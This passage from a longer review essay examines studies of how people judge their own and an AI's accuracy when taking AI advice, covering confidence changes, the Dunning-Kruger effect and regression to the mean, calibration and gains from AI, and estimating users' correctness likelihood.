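People who asked for advice became more confident in the AI, while those who declined it became more confident in themselves. Because people chose whether to receive advice, these changes might reflect differences between the two groups. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore randomly assigned 146 people to receive advice on the second and third events and 154 to receive none.

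Advice raised later confidence in the AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers conclude that it also raised self-confidence, but the evidence is weaker. Participants who began with average self-confidence ended with equal self-confidence whether or not they received advice. Later self-confidence was less strongly related to earlier self-confidence after advice (a slope of 0.68) than without it (0.79).

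The difference between the slopes implies that advice left people who began one standard deviation below average in confidence about 0.11 standard deviations more confident than they would otherwise have been, and people who began one standard deviation above average about 0.11 less confident. Advice may therefore have reassured unsure people and made confident people more cautious. People who copied more of the advice finished more confident in themselves, but the researchers did not assign people to copy, so copying may not have caused the difference.

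Receiving advice made no significant difference to either kind of confidence before the final event, which everyone planned alone. Two pieces of advice may have been too few to change people's general opinion of themselves, and the events were quite different from each other.

### The steps that people missed

Without telling participants, the researchers removed one key step from each piece of advice in the first experiment and three in the second. In the first, 15% of the plans by people who asked for advice included the removed step, compared with 30% of the plans by people who declined it. In the second, participants included 18% of the removed steps with advice and 25% without it. Because the second experiment used random assignment, it is good evidence that the advice itself caused participants to omit steps, even though they had read that AI systems can make mistakes.

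Most people without advice missed these steps too, so poor checking explains only some of the omissions. Advice also made the plans more complete overall. In the second experiment, plans written with advice contained 56% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 44% for plans written without it. However, GPT-4 both wrote the advice and scored the plans, so the scores may have favoured plans that copied the advice.

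Confidence in the AI did not predict who added the missing steps in either experiment. People with more self-confidence added more of them in the second experiment but not in the first.

### A law test with ChatGPT

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, gave people 20 logic problems with right answers from the American law school admission test. For each problem, participants had to send ChatGPT at least one message, then answer and rate their confidence. At the end, they estimated how many problems they had answered correctly. A second experiment added a group that worked without AI.

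| Group | Right answers | Estimated right answers | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with ChatGPT (246 people) | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second experiment, with ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second experiment, without AI (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

The first experiment had no unaided group, so the researchers compared its participants with 3,543 people in an earlier study, who had averaged 9.5 on the same problems. They report a gain of three points and say participants overestimated their own scores by four, though both figures were about 3.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, slightly more than the people who used it.

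HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news item from a Finnish research institute, attributes the overestimation to AI. The second experiment doesn't support this, because people without AI overestimated their scores by just as much. ChatGPT raised people's scores and their estimates by similar amounts. Discrimination, or how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones, was also almost the same, with an average AUC of 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without.

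### Low skill and overestimation

People who do badly on a test usually overestimate their scores more than people who do well, a pattern called the Dunning-Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues tested for it with a model that, in simplified form, is

share right = Φ(skill)

share believed right = Φ((skill + bias) / noise)

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts any number into a share between 0 and 1. A positive bias raises everyone's estimates. Noise above 1 pulls estimates closer together, so they reflect differences in skill less well and weak performers overestimate more. The researchers count the effect as present only if bias is above 0 and noise above 1.

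Noise was 1.78 in the earlier unaided study and 1.01 with ChatGPT. In the second experiment, it was 1.53 without ChatGPT and 1.13 with it, and the researchers could not distinguish 1.13 from 1. With the second experiment's values, an unaided person who gets 31% right would believe she got about 56%, and one who gets 69% right would believe she got about 79%. People with the same scores who used ChatGPT would believe they got about 55% and 84%. The stronger performer still overestimates her score by less than the weaker one does, but the difference is smaller with ChatGPT.

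The effect disappeared only in this technical sense. In the first experiment, the lowest-scoring group using ChatGPT still overestimated their scores by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. People using ChatGPT also performed so similarly that there was little difference for them to notice. More than half the participants scored 14, 15 or 16, and nobody scored higher, so the average estimate of 16.5 was above the best actual score. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have made people equally skilled and equally unaware of how well they were doing.

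### AI literacy and payment

The participants who used ChatGPT also completed a questionnaire about their knowledge of AI. Those who rated their technical understanding higher tended to overestimate their scores more, but the correlations were weak (0.21 and 0.20 in the two experiments), accounting for about 4% of the variation. Ratings of practical skill with AI were not significantly correlated with overestimation in either experiment.

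Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, told HIIT that higher AI literacy leads to more overconfidence. The correlations can't show this because participants rated their own literacy. People who tend to rate themselves highly may do so for both their technical knowledge and their test scores.

In the second experiment, participants expected extra pay if their estimated score was close to their actual score. They still overestimated by 3.8 points, so a lack of financial incentive can't fully explain the error. But the bonus was only £0.50, and every group in that experiment was offered it, so a larger reward might still help. Because the bonus depended on the accuracy of the estimate rather than the number of right answers, it also gave participants little reason to correct ChatGPT's mistakes.

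### Confidence in an answer and in checking it

People can believe an answer is right without being able to show that it is. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) asked about both in three surveys over six months at a German university campus, reported in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*. The surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, and each included the same four mathematical problems. The hardest was to find the most profitable plan within a set of constraints.

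| Hardest problem | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked ChatGPT | 41% | 44% | 64% |
| Thought the solution was right | 64% | 81% | 94% |
| Thought they could prove it | 67% | 64% | 80% |
| Gave a right answer | 50% | 47% | 48% |

By the third survey, people were much more confident in their solutions but no more accurate. Fewer people believed they could prove their solution than believed it was right, which suggests that some knew they were taking it on trust.

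The percentages aren't all based on the same people. The 94% is consistent with 15 out of 16 people, but 23 people answered the problem and 11 of them were right. Even if all 11 were among those 15, at least four people were wrong about their solution.

Hümmer and colleagues emphasise that people became less confident in checking answers. In the general questions, the share who felt able to check a complex problem fell from 65% to 59% between the first and third surveys. But on the hardest actual problem, the share who thought they could prove their solution rose from 67% to 80%. With about 20 people per survey, one person changes a percentage by about five points. The participants also varied between surveys, and there was no group without AI, so we can't conclude from the study that using ChatGPT caused the change. Its results are better treated as a reason to ask about confidence in checking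 separately.

### Overrating oneself and overrating the assisted result

Participants in the first law-test experiment seem to have overestimated both how well they would have done alone and how well they did with AI help. They thought they would have got 11.6 problems right without AI, about two more than the earlier unaided participants averaged. They also thought ChatGPT would have got 17.7 right by itself, four more than it did. They may therefore have overestimated their assisted scores largely because they overestimated ChatGPT.

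Overestimating oneself and overestimating the AI have different consequences. Suppose a woman would get 60 of 100 questions right alone, while an AI would get 75 right. If she believes she would get 80 right, she sees no reason to ask, and gets 15 fewer right than if she had used the AI's answers. If she does ask but believes 95 of the AI's answers are right, she expects checking them to turn up at most five mistakes, when there are 25.

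Correcting her estimate of her own ability may not correct her estimate of the AI's. Learning that she would get only 60 right gives her a reason to ask the AI, but she still wouldn't know that a quarter of its answers are wrong. Lowering her self-confidence might even make her check less. Koch describes a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which people who were more confident in their own abilities reported evaluating AI output more actively, while those who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking. The answers were self-reported, but the survey suggests that self-confidence can discourage people from asking for advice and still encourage them to check it.

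People sometimes underrate their unaided skill. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people took a six-question test and on average underestimated their scores by 0.5 to 0.9 of a question, depending on the group. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students expected to get about 37% of a test right and got 51%. Students without access to AI thought it would raise their scores by 25.5 percentage points, but the actual effect was 3.9 points. Those with access, most of whom had used it, predicted 3.0 points, so experience with AI may correct exaggerated expectations of it.

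Success with an AI may also lead people to overrate what they can do without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had worked with an AI rated their success in a later round without help higher than people who had never had help did, although they did not reliably perform better. The event planners did not show this effect, perhaps because each event was a new kind of task.

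## People who overrate their own skill: a logic-task experiment

Someone who overestimates how good she is at a task may keep her own answers when the AI's are better. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju tested this with 249 people and a set of hard logic questions. People who overestimated their scores switched to the AI's answers less often, but the way the researchers sorted participants could have produced most of that result by itself.

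### The questions and the AI

Each question had a short passage and four possible answers. In one passage, a physician notes that ulcer prescriptions are much rarer in his country than in two similar ones, and concludes that people in his country get fewer ulcers. Participants had to pick the statement that would most strengthen his argument. The correct answer was that people with ulcers are just as likely to get a prescription in his country as in the other two.

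Participants answered each question before and after seeing the AI's answer. They worked through six questions, then four, then another six, and earned a bonus of £0.10 for each right final answer. The researchers set the AI's answers in advance so that four were right in each batch of six and two were right in the batch of four. Half of the participants also saw highlights on the five pieces of text that a language model had weighted most heavily. Separately, half received a tutorial during the four middle questions.

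*Knowing Better Than the AI*, Kuiper's (2022) master's thesis on the same experiment, reports that participants got 41% of their first answers right. With advice they got 57% right, still below the AI's 67%. The highlights didn't help. In the first batch, people who saw them got 55% of final answers right and people who didn't got 60%, a difference that could be due to chance.

After each batch of six tasks, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right. Someone who guessed too high may have been overrating the AI rather than her own skill, as in the law test that Fernandes and colleagues ran with ChatGPT.

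### Overestimators and everyone else

He and colleagues subtracted each person's actual score on the first batch of questions from the score that person had estimated. They called anyone with a positive result an overestimator, whether the difference was one question or five.

| First batch | Overestimated | Accurate | Underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 101 | 76 | 72 |
| Right final answers | 45% | 61% | 72% |
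| Switch fraction | 32% | 53% | 50% |
| Relative AI reliance | 27% | 58% | 65% |
| Relative self-reliance | 27% | 41% | 67% |

Overestimators switched in only a third of disagreements, while the others switched in about half. Overestimators corrected few of their wrong answers after right advice and kept few of their right answers after wrong advice, although the second result's difference from the accurate group could be due to chance. He and colleagues conclude that overestimating themselves makes people rely too little on AI, which lowers their accuracy.

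The underestimators did best, which doesn't fit that explanation well. If knowing one's own ability helps people use advice, the accurate group should have done best. The underestimators switched about as often as the accurate group and were much better at keeping right answers.

### The Dunning-Kruger effect

He and colleagues interpret overestimation in their experiment as a sign of the Dunning-Kruger effect because it was most common among the weakest performers. Of the 63 participants with the lowest scores, 46 overestimated themselves, compared with 7 of the 63 with the highest scores.

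Justin Kruger and David Dunning described the effect in 1999. In their logic test, the weakest quarter of participants scored at the 12th percentile on average but put their reasoning ability at the 68th, according to *Primus inter pares effect in high schools*. They argue that unskilled people carry a dual burden, because the skills they lack are the ones they would need to notice their mistakes. In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) give the example of grammar, where judging whether a sentence is grammatical takes the same knowledge as writing a grammatical one.

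Critics reply that luck can produce the pattern without any difference in self-knowledge. Suppose 64 people take a quiz with six true-or-false questions. All of them have exactly a 50% chance of getting each question right, and all of them know this, so each estimates a score of three. On average, their scores will come out like this:

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
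| People | 1 | 6 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 6 | 1 |
| Estimate minus score | +3 | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

The 22 people who score below three overestimate their scores by 1.4 questions on average, and the 22 who score above three underestimate theirs by the same amount. The low scorers are just as skilled as everyone else and know precisely how skilled they are, even though they look incompetent and unaware of it. If both groups took another quiz, each would average three, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

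Real low scorers usually overestimate by more than high scorers underestimate. People's belief that they are better than average is enough to explain this. If all 64 people estimated their score at four instead of three, the 22 lowest scorers would overestimate by an average of 2.4 questions, and the 22 highest would underestimate by only 0.4. Such beliefs are common. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, cite a survey in which 94% of college professors rated their own performance above average.

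The limits of the scale also affect self-estimates. A student who usually scores 95 out of 100 can't overestimate by more than five points, but she can underestimate by far more. Magnus and Peresetsky studied 665 economics students in Moscow who predicted their marks in a statistics exam. A model containing only random error and these limits reproduced the usual pattern almost perfectly, even though the students' average prediction was slightly below their average mark (38.6 against 39.8).

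Researchers can remove regression to the mean by measuring skill on one set of questions and overestimation on another, so that bad luck on the first set doesn't affect the second. McIntosh and colleagues did this with 151 current and former university students, who chose the missing piece in grids of shapes. They used 48 puzzles to measure skill and another 90 to compare scores with estimates. Less skilled participants still overestimated more (a correlation of −0.43), so regression to the mean can't be the whole explanation. *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* makes the same point in Kruger and Dunning's defence, citing parts of their original work and a 2008 follow-up.

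But the dual burden didn't explain the remaining pattern either. After each of the 90 puzzles, participants had rated their confidence in their answer from 1 to 4. Less skilled participants were appropriately less confident than the others. Their ratings were worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but a statistical analysis showed that this contributed almost nothing to their overestimates, which came overwhelmingly from their low scores. People seem to have only a vague and rather optimistic idea of their total score, and this idea is furthest from the truth for those who did badly.

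The logic experiment shows the same vagueness. Kuiper reports that participants also placed themselves on a scale from 0 (worst of all participants) to 100 (best). On average, both the lowest and the highest scorers put themselves between 53 and 60.

*The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* also found that people who did badly on a knowledge test were less confident overall, but that their confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were right. This could still matter for AI advice, because such people may be quite willing to switch to an AI's answer but do so on the wrong questions.

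### How much of the result could be luck

The objection applies to the reliance figures as well as to the self-estimates. Participants were scored on their final answers, and the AI was right two-thirds of the time, so switching to its answers usually raised their scores. Those who rarely switched tended to score lower, which made their estimates more likely to be too high. Under-reliance may therefore have caused the overestimation rather than resulted from it. Participants also gave their estimates after making the decisions that the estimates were supposed to explain.

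A calculation based on the experiment's averages shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose all participants are equally skilled and get 41% of their first answers right. They are also equally willing to follow the AI, switching at random in 45% of disagreements. Half of them always estimate a score of three and the other half always estimate four, however well they did. Sorting these identical people as He and colleagues did gives:

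| Identical participants | Overestimated | Accurate | Underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of participants | 44% | 31% | 25% |
| Right final answers | 37% | 58% | 75% |
| Switch fraction | 38% | 51% | 54% |
| Relative AI reliance | 29% | 54% | 77% |
| Relative self-reliance | 32% | 54% | 77% |

These figures are close to the real ones, and the underestimators again do best. The figures here are rates for each group as a whole, whereas He and colleagues averaged individual participants' rates, which would change the numbers somewhat but not the pattern. Since luck alone can produce group differences this large, the experiment gives little evidence that overestimating oneself causes under-reliance.

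The experiment doesn't show that the idea is wrong, either. In other experiments, people who stated their confidence before seeing the advice switched less often when they were more confident. A better test of overall self-estimates would ask for them before the AI appears and use different questions to measure reliance on its advice.

The objection doesn't affect the finding that participants as a whole used the AI too little. They would have got more questions right by following the AI every time, and that comparison involves no self-estimates. Low scorers did usually overestimate their scores, but it is doubtful that they did so because they lacked insight, and that this made them reject the AI's advice.

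### The tutorial

The tutorial was meant to correct participants' opinions of themselves by showing them their mistakes. It worked as follows on each of the four middle questions:

1. The participant chose an answer alone.
2. She saw the AI's answer and made a final choice.
3. If her final choice was right, a message told her so.
4. If it was wrong, she saw the right answer next to her own and the AI's, with an explanation of why the right answer was better and why hers was wrong.

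The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, because they expected people to doubt a correction with no explanation. They chose questions that some people in a small pilot study had got wrong, so that most participants would have mistakes to learn from. The AI was wrong on two of the four questions, so the tutorial also showed participants its errors. Participants without the tutorial answered the same questions and saw the same advice, but got no feedback.

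He and colleagues report that the tutorial was highly effective at correcting self-assessment. Among the 87 people who took it after misjudging their first score, the average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. But these people were chosen because their first estimates were wrong, so some improvement was likely even without the tutorial. The identical participants in the calculation above would improve by 0.44 of a question without learning anything.

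Kuiper's thesis includes the comparison needed to check this, which the published paper leaves out. Among people who had misjudged their first score, the average error fell by 0.53 of a question for those who got the tutorial and by 0.47 for the 86 who did not. The difference is far too small to distinguish from chance, so the experiment provides no good evidence that the tutorial improved self-assessment.

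Its effects on reliance seemed to depend on how people had first judged themselves:

| | Overestimators before | Overestimators after | Underestimators before | Underestimators after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | 46% | 51% | 73% | 55% |
| Switch fraction | 31% | 36% | 47% | 48% |
| Relative AI reliance | 24% | 36% | 68% | 45% |
| Relative self-reliance | 29% | 52% | 72% | 30% |

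None of the overestimators' gains met the study's strict threshold for statistical significance, but the underestimators' losses did, except for the switch fraction, which barely changed. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have made underestimators think too highly of themselves, or that seeing the AI's mistakes made them less willing to follow its advice.

Regression to the mean is a simpler explanation for most of this. The underestimators had scored unusually well on the first batch and the overestimators unusually badly, so chance alone would bring both groups back towards the average. They finished only four points apart. The underestimators' relative self-reliance fell below that of the former overestimators, which could indicate real harm. But only two questions in each batch came with wrong advice, so many participants' scores on this measure depended on a single answer.

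He and colleagues also found that changes in self-assessment accounted for 59% of the overestimators' changes in accuracy. Much of this link is arithmetic, because self-assessment here is the estimate minus the score. When someone gets one more question right and leaves her estimate unchanged, her self-assessment falls by one.

Neither the paper nor the thesis compares underestimators who took the tutorial with those who didn't. Others could make this comparison using the experiment's data, which *user interaction dataset for chi 2023 paper knowing about knowing* (2025) makes public. If underestimators without the tutorial lost about as much accuracy as those who took it, the tutorial didn't cause the loss.

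When Kuiper combined everyone who had misjudged their first score, people who had taken the tutorial corrected 40% of their wrong answers after right advice, compared with 52% for people who hadn't. This difference also missed the study's threshold, but it suggests that the tutorial, if it had any effect, made people follow the AI less. That would make sense, since they had just learned that the AI was wrong on half of the tutorial questions. They also reported less trust in the AI at the end than people without the tutorial (3.0 against 3.3 on a five-point scale). However, their trust was already 3.0 before the tutorial, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

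### What a total score leaves out

A tutorial that taught people to estimate their scores perfectly would be of limited use when they disagree with an AI. McIntosh and colleagues point out that a person who reports her total correctly may have good insight or may have made a lucky guess. Even if she knows she got four out of ten questions right, she may not know which four.

Suppose two women each get four of ten questions right alone, and both estimate four. An AI gets 70% of such questions right, whether or not the women know the answer. The first woman can tell which of her answers are right. She keeps those four and takes the AI's answers to the other six, so she can expect a score of 4 + 0.7 × 6 = 8.2.

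The second woman knows only her total. As far as she can tell, each of her answers has a 40% chance of being right, so she does best by always taking the AI's answer, and she can expect a score of 7. To do as well as the first woman, she would need to get better at judging individual answers, which she can't learn from feedback on her total.

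## Who gains from AI help: an age-guessing experiment

In the logic experiment, He and colleagues measured people's self-knowledge and their use of AI from the same answers, so luck in those answers could make the two look related. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, avoided this problem by measuring people's self-knowledge on one set of photographs and their gains from AI on another. The 2025 journal version has the same conclusions.

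### Photographs with and without AI

The researchers recruited 732 people online in the United States and showed each one 160 photographs of faces. For each photograph, participants moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how likely they thought the person was to be over 21. Half of the people pictured were aged 16 to 19 and half were 23 to 26. Participants never learned whether they were right. They could win $5, and the researchers told them that reporting honestly gave them the best chance of winning.

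The photographs came in eight blocks of 20. In the treated blocks (2, 3, 5 and 8), 493 randomly chosen participants saw an AI's estimate beside each photograph, while the other 239 judged the same photographs alone. Nobody had help in the other four blocks, which the researchers used to measure each person's own accuracy and confidence. They mixed the two kinds of block so that tiredness would affect both about equally.

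The AI was more accurate than about 94% of the people who worked alone. Judging by the number of responses in the paper's appendix, it was right about 76% of the time. Participants read that it was calibrated, and better than the average person but not as good as the best. The researchers chose the 160 photographs partly to make the AI's confidence match its accuracy. An AI used in practice may not be calibrated in this way.

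The AI's estimate appeared together with the photograph, so the researchers compared the accuracy of people with and without AI instead of counting switches.

### Net confidence

A slider position of 20 counted as answering "under 21" with 80% confidence. Caplin and colleagues used the untreated blocks to calculate each person's ability, which is simply the share of right answers, and two further measures:

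net confidence = average confidence − accuracy

calibration = −|net confidence|

Someone who is 76% confident on average and right 65% of the time has a net confidence of +11 points and a calibration score of −11, where zero is perfect. An underconfident person with a net confidence of −11 points gets the same calibration score.

Net confidence is a cruder measure than expected calibration error, because overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others. If a person gets eight of ten answers right at 60% confidence and seven of ten right at 90%, her confidence and accuracy both average 75%, so her net confidence is zero, but her expected calibration error is 0.20. The researchers repeated the analysis with a measure of how closely people's stated probabilities tracked the true ages, and again found that better-calibrated people gained more.

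Of the people working alone, 79.5% were overconfident. As a group, they were right 65.5% of the time, but their confidence averaged about 76%, 10.6 points higher than their accuracy and almost exactly equal to the AI's. If the AI was as well calibrated as the researchers intended, the average confidence gap was close to zero, even though the AI was about 11 points more accurate.

The analysis has to separate calibration from ability because both depend on accuracy. If two people are each 76% confident on average, but one is right 60% of the time and the other 70%, the first has a worse calibration score only because she is worse at guessing ages. She also has more to gain from a good AI, so without an adjustment for ability, her larger gain could hide any harm from poor calibration. This happened when Martin (2026), one of the researchers, repeated the analysis with 227 radiologists in *Revisiting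 the ABCs of Working with AI*. He found no link between calibration and gains from AI until he adjusted for ability. Even then the link was small, and in several checks he couldn't distinguish it from chance.

### Who gained the most

The researchers estimated this equation for accuracy in the treated blocks:

accuracy = a + b × ability + c × calibration + AI × (d + e × ability + f × calibration)

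"AI" is 1 for people who had AI help and 0 for the others, so the part in brackets is the gain from AI. A person of average ability and calibration gains d. The interaction terms, e and f, are the changes in this gain when ability or calibration is one standard deviation higher and the other stays the same.

AI help raised average accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5% to 72.4%. People one standard deviation higher in ability gained 2.2 points less, while people one standard deviation better calibrated gained 1.4 points more (95% confidence interval about 0.3 to 2.4). Calibration had no detectable effect on accuracy when people worked alone.

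The estimates imply the following results for four hypothetical people, each one standard deviation above or below average in ability and in calibration:

| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ability, well calibrated | 62.2% | 71.9% | 9.7 |
| Low ability, badly calibrated | 61.8% | 68.8% | 7.0 |
| High ability, well calibrated | 70.1% | 75.5% | 5.4 |
| High ability, badly calibrated | 69.8% | 72.4% | 2.6 |

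The person who gains the most is still less accurate than both high-ability people, and none of the four is as accurate as the AI.

The researchers assigned AI help at random but couldn't do the same with calibration, so well-calibrated people may also have been more careful or attentive. Intelligence doesn't seem to explain the result, since the estimate barely changed when the researchers adjusted for scores on a short reasoning test.

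### Self-knowledge or low confidence

Overconfident and underconfident people should make different mistakes with an AI. Caplin and colleagues tested this by analysing the photographs the AI judged correctly separately from those it got wrong. AI help raised the average person's accuracy by 13.6 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 17.4 points when it was wrong. For people whose net confidence was one standard deviation higher, the gain was 2.5 points smaller and the loss was 1.9 points smaller. More confident people therefore benefited less from the AI's correct answers. Less confident people were hurt more by its mistakes, although this second difference could be due to chance.

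The AI was right about three times as often as it was wrong, so the right answers people missed mattered more. Overall, people gained about 1.5 points less for each additional standard deviation of net confidence.

This makes the main result harder to interpret. Four in five participants were overconfident, so among people of equal ability, the better calibrated were nearly always the less confident. They may have gained more because they knew how good they were, or only because their lower confidence led them to follow a good AI more often. Comparing underconfident people with calibrated people of the same ability could settle this. The underconfident should gain less if self-knowledge matters, and more if low confidence is enough, but the experiment had too few of them to tell. Repeating it with an AI less accurate than most participants would also help, because low confidence would then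 be a disadvantage.

The economist Philip Marx, one of the researchers, says in a press release from the journal's publisher, *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* (INFORMS, 2026), that AI rewards people "who understand when to rely on it." Net confidence doesn't show whether someone understands this, because she can be perfectly calibrated without knowing which of her answers to give up.

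### Errors in measuring ability

Eighty photographs give only a rough measure of ability. Someone who would be right 65% of the time in the long run could easily score between 55% and 75%. This error could make calibration appear to have an effect that it doesn't have. Suppose two people both score 65%, but one is more confident because she is better and had bad luck. She has less to gain from AI, so her confidence would seem to have reduced her gain even if it made no difference.

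The researchers checked for measurement error in two ways. First, if confident people were better than their scores suggested, they should also have done better in the treated blocks when they had no AI, but they didn't. Second, the researchers randomly split the 80 photographs in half 10,000 times, each time using a person's results on one half to correct for luck in the other. This correction raised the estimated effect of calibration from 1.4 to 1.8 points but made it less precise. Measurement error is therefore unlikely to have produced the result.

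Three of the four untreated blocks came after participants had begun to see the AI's estimates. The published figures imply that people with access to the AI were about 0.18 standard deviations more accurate in the untreated blocks than people without it, a difference that would arise by chance only about one time in 50. Those with access may have learned something about faces from the AI, or been slightly better from the start, though they did no better on the reasoning test. If the AI's estimates also changed their confidence, the calibration scores partly reflect how people responded to the AI and are less suitable for predicting who would benefit from it.

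### What the inequality simulation assumes

Less able participants gained more from AI, so it narrowed the differences in accuracy. Caplin and colleagues measured these differences by the interquartile range, the distance between a person better than a quarter of the group and one better than three quarters of it. They then simulated a group in which everyone was perfectly calibrated:

| Interquartile range, in points of accuracy | Without AI | With AI |
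|---|---|---|
| Actual calibration | 5.84 | 3.86 |
| Perfect calibration | 5.80 | 2.30 |

AI reduced the range by 34%, and in a simulation with perfect calibration it reduced the range by 61%. The less able participants also tended to be the worst calibrated, which kept them from gaining as much as they could have. In the simulation, everyone is equally well calibrated, so people differ only in ability, and ability matters less than half as much with AI as without it.

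The researchers made these predictions by setting everyone's net confidence to zero in their equation and leaving ability unchanged. This assumes that a badly calibrated person who became well calibrated would gain as much from AI as people who were already well calibrated. It also assumes that the effect stays linear all the way to perfect calibration. The ranges describe predicted accuracy rather than actual scores, so they leave out luck and every difference between people that the equation doesn't include. Actual scores would be more spread out in all four cases.

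Smaller differences on one task don't necessarily mean less inequality at work either. In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, Lichtinger points out that junior and senior staff usually do different tasks, and that AI may be more likely to replace the junior ones.

### Copying the AI instead

Of the participants who had AI help, 68% would have been more accurate if they had copied its answer every time. Participants with AI help set their slider within a percentage point of the AI's estimate in only 6% of responses, compared with 2% for people who couldn't see it.

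Most participants would have done better by always copying the AI's answers than by improving their calibration. Copying would have raised average accuracy from 72.4% to about 76%. To gain as much from calibration, a participant would have had to improve it by nearly three standard deviations, even if the whole estimated effect of calibration is causal. Copying would also have reduced the interquartile range of accuracy to zero, since everyone would have had the same score.

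Better self-knowledge could in principle help more. When the AI was wrong, people working alone were right 53% of the time, so someone who always knew whether to trust herself or the AI would have been right on about 89% of photographs. This figure overstates the value of her own judgment, because a coin toss in its place would still give 88%. The AI tended to be wrong on photographs that people also found hard, so their judgment added little.

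Self-knowledge is more useful when people and AI are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), groups of three people were right on 62.5% of items and an AI on 65.3%, but always choosing the better of the two answers would have been right on about 78%. There is much less to gain when the AI is much more accurate than people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that handing some cases to people improved on such an AI by only 0.2 to 0.4 points, partly because the AI's confidence poorly predicted which cases people would do better on.

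Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, compared the two remedies directly. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, using probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They gave the AI too little weight, almost entirely because they were overconfident in their own information. The researchers estimate that fully correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. In a second experiment, they applied the AI's answer automatically unless its probability was between 33% and 69%, and let people who could see its estimate judge the rest. This raised accuracy from 72.3% to 74.9% without requiring people to assess themselves more accurately.

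In a 2026 revision, they estimated what would happen with a stronger AI:

| | AI alone | People decide, with AI help | Best mix | Share left to people in the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

People who decided with GPT-4o's help were slightly more accurate than GPT-4o alone, but people who decided with GPT-5.6 Sol's help would be less accurate than that model alone. These estimates assume that people respond to a stated probability in the same way whichever AI it comes from. People who knew they were using a much better AI might defer to it more.

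Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*. If an AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, the AI eventually does better alone than with a person making the final decision. People can delay that point by learning to use the AI's advice better.

However, deference depends partly on self-knowledge. An employer can apply an AI's answers automatically, but people who are free to choose need a reason to defer. Participants in the age experiment knew that the AI was worse than the best people, so anyone who wrongly believed she was among the best had a reason to ignore it.

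## Showing users how likely they are to be right

Training might teach people to judge when an AI is more likely to be right than they are, but a system could also judge this for them. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) built a system that estimates a user's correctness likelihood (the probability that she would get a particular case right without help) and compares it with the AI's confidence.

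They chose this approach because people's own reports of their confidence looked unreliable. In a small pilot study, participants' stated confidence had no detectable relationship with their accuracy. This is weak evidence, since small studies often miss modest relationships. A study with 20 participants, for example, would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about three times in four. In the law test with ChatGPT, people's confidence did separate their right answers from their wrong ones slightly better than chance.

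### From 20 answers to a percentage

Ma and colleagues used the income task described at the start, with five facts about each person. The method has four steps:

1. The user judges 20 profiles without help.
2. A program fits a decision tree to her answers and turns it into if-then rules, such as "over 30 with more than 13 years of education: over $50,000".
3. She looks through the rules and can change, add or delete any of them.
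4. For each new profile, the system finds the ten most similar people whose incomes it already knows. It uses her rules to predict what she would have said about each of them, and checks those predicted answers against the real incomes.

Twenty answers rarely include enough cases similar to the new one, so the system uses the rules to guess how she would have judged thousands of people she never saw.

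The estimate gives similar cases more weight than distant ones:

correctness likelihood = (1/N) × Σᵢ [wᵢ × rightᵢ + (1 − wᵢ) × 0.5]

wᵢ = α / (α + dᵢ)

N is the number of similar cases, or neighbours. For neighbour i, "right" is 1 if the user's predicted answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and d is the neighbour's distance from the new profile. The constant α controls how quickly the weight w falls with distance. Ma and colleagues set N to 10 and α to 2. A neighbour identical to the new profile gets a weight of 1, while a very distant one counts as close to a 50% chance of being right.

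Suppose all ten neighbours are at distance 2, so each has a weight of 2 / (2 + 2) = 0.5. A correct predicted answer then adds 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.25. If the user's rules get eight of the ten right, her correctness likelihood is

(8 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.25) / 10 = 65%

If the ten neighbours were identical to the new profile, the same eight right answers would give 80%. With an AI that is 70% confident, the system would then favour the user, whereas it would favour the AI if the neighbours were at a distance of 2. That is about the median distance between two people in the data. The nearest ten among some 34,000 people should usually be much closer, so the pull towards 50% is normally weaker than in this example.

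### How well the estimates work

Ma and colleagues tested the method on 30 people, who judged another 20 profiles without AI. The edited rules correctly predicted 80.7% of their answers, compared with 77.5% for the unedited rules. That difference could be due to chance, so the editing step may not be worth the user's time.

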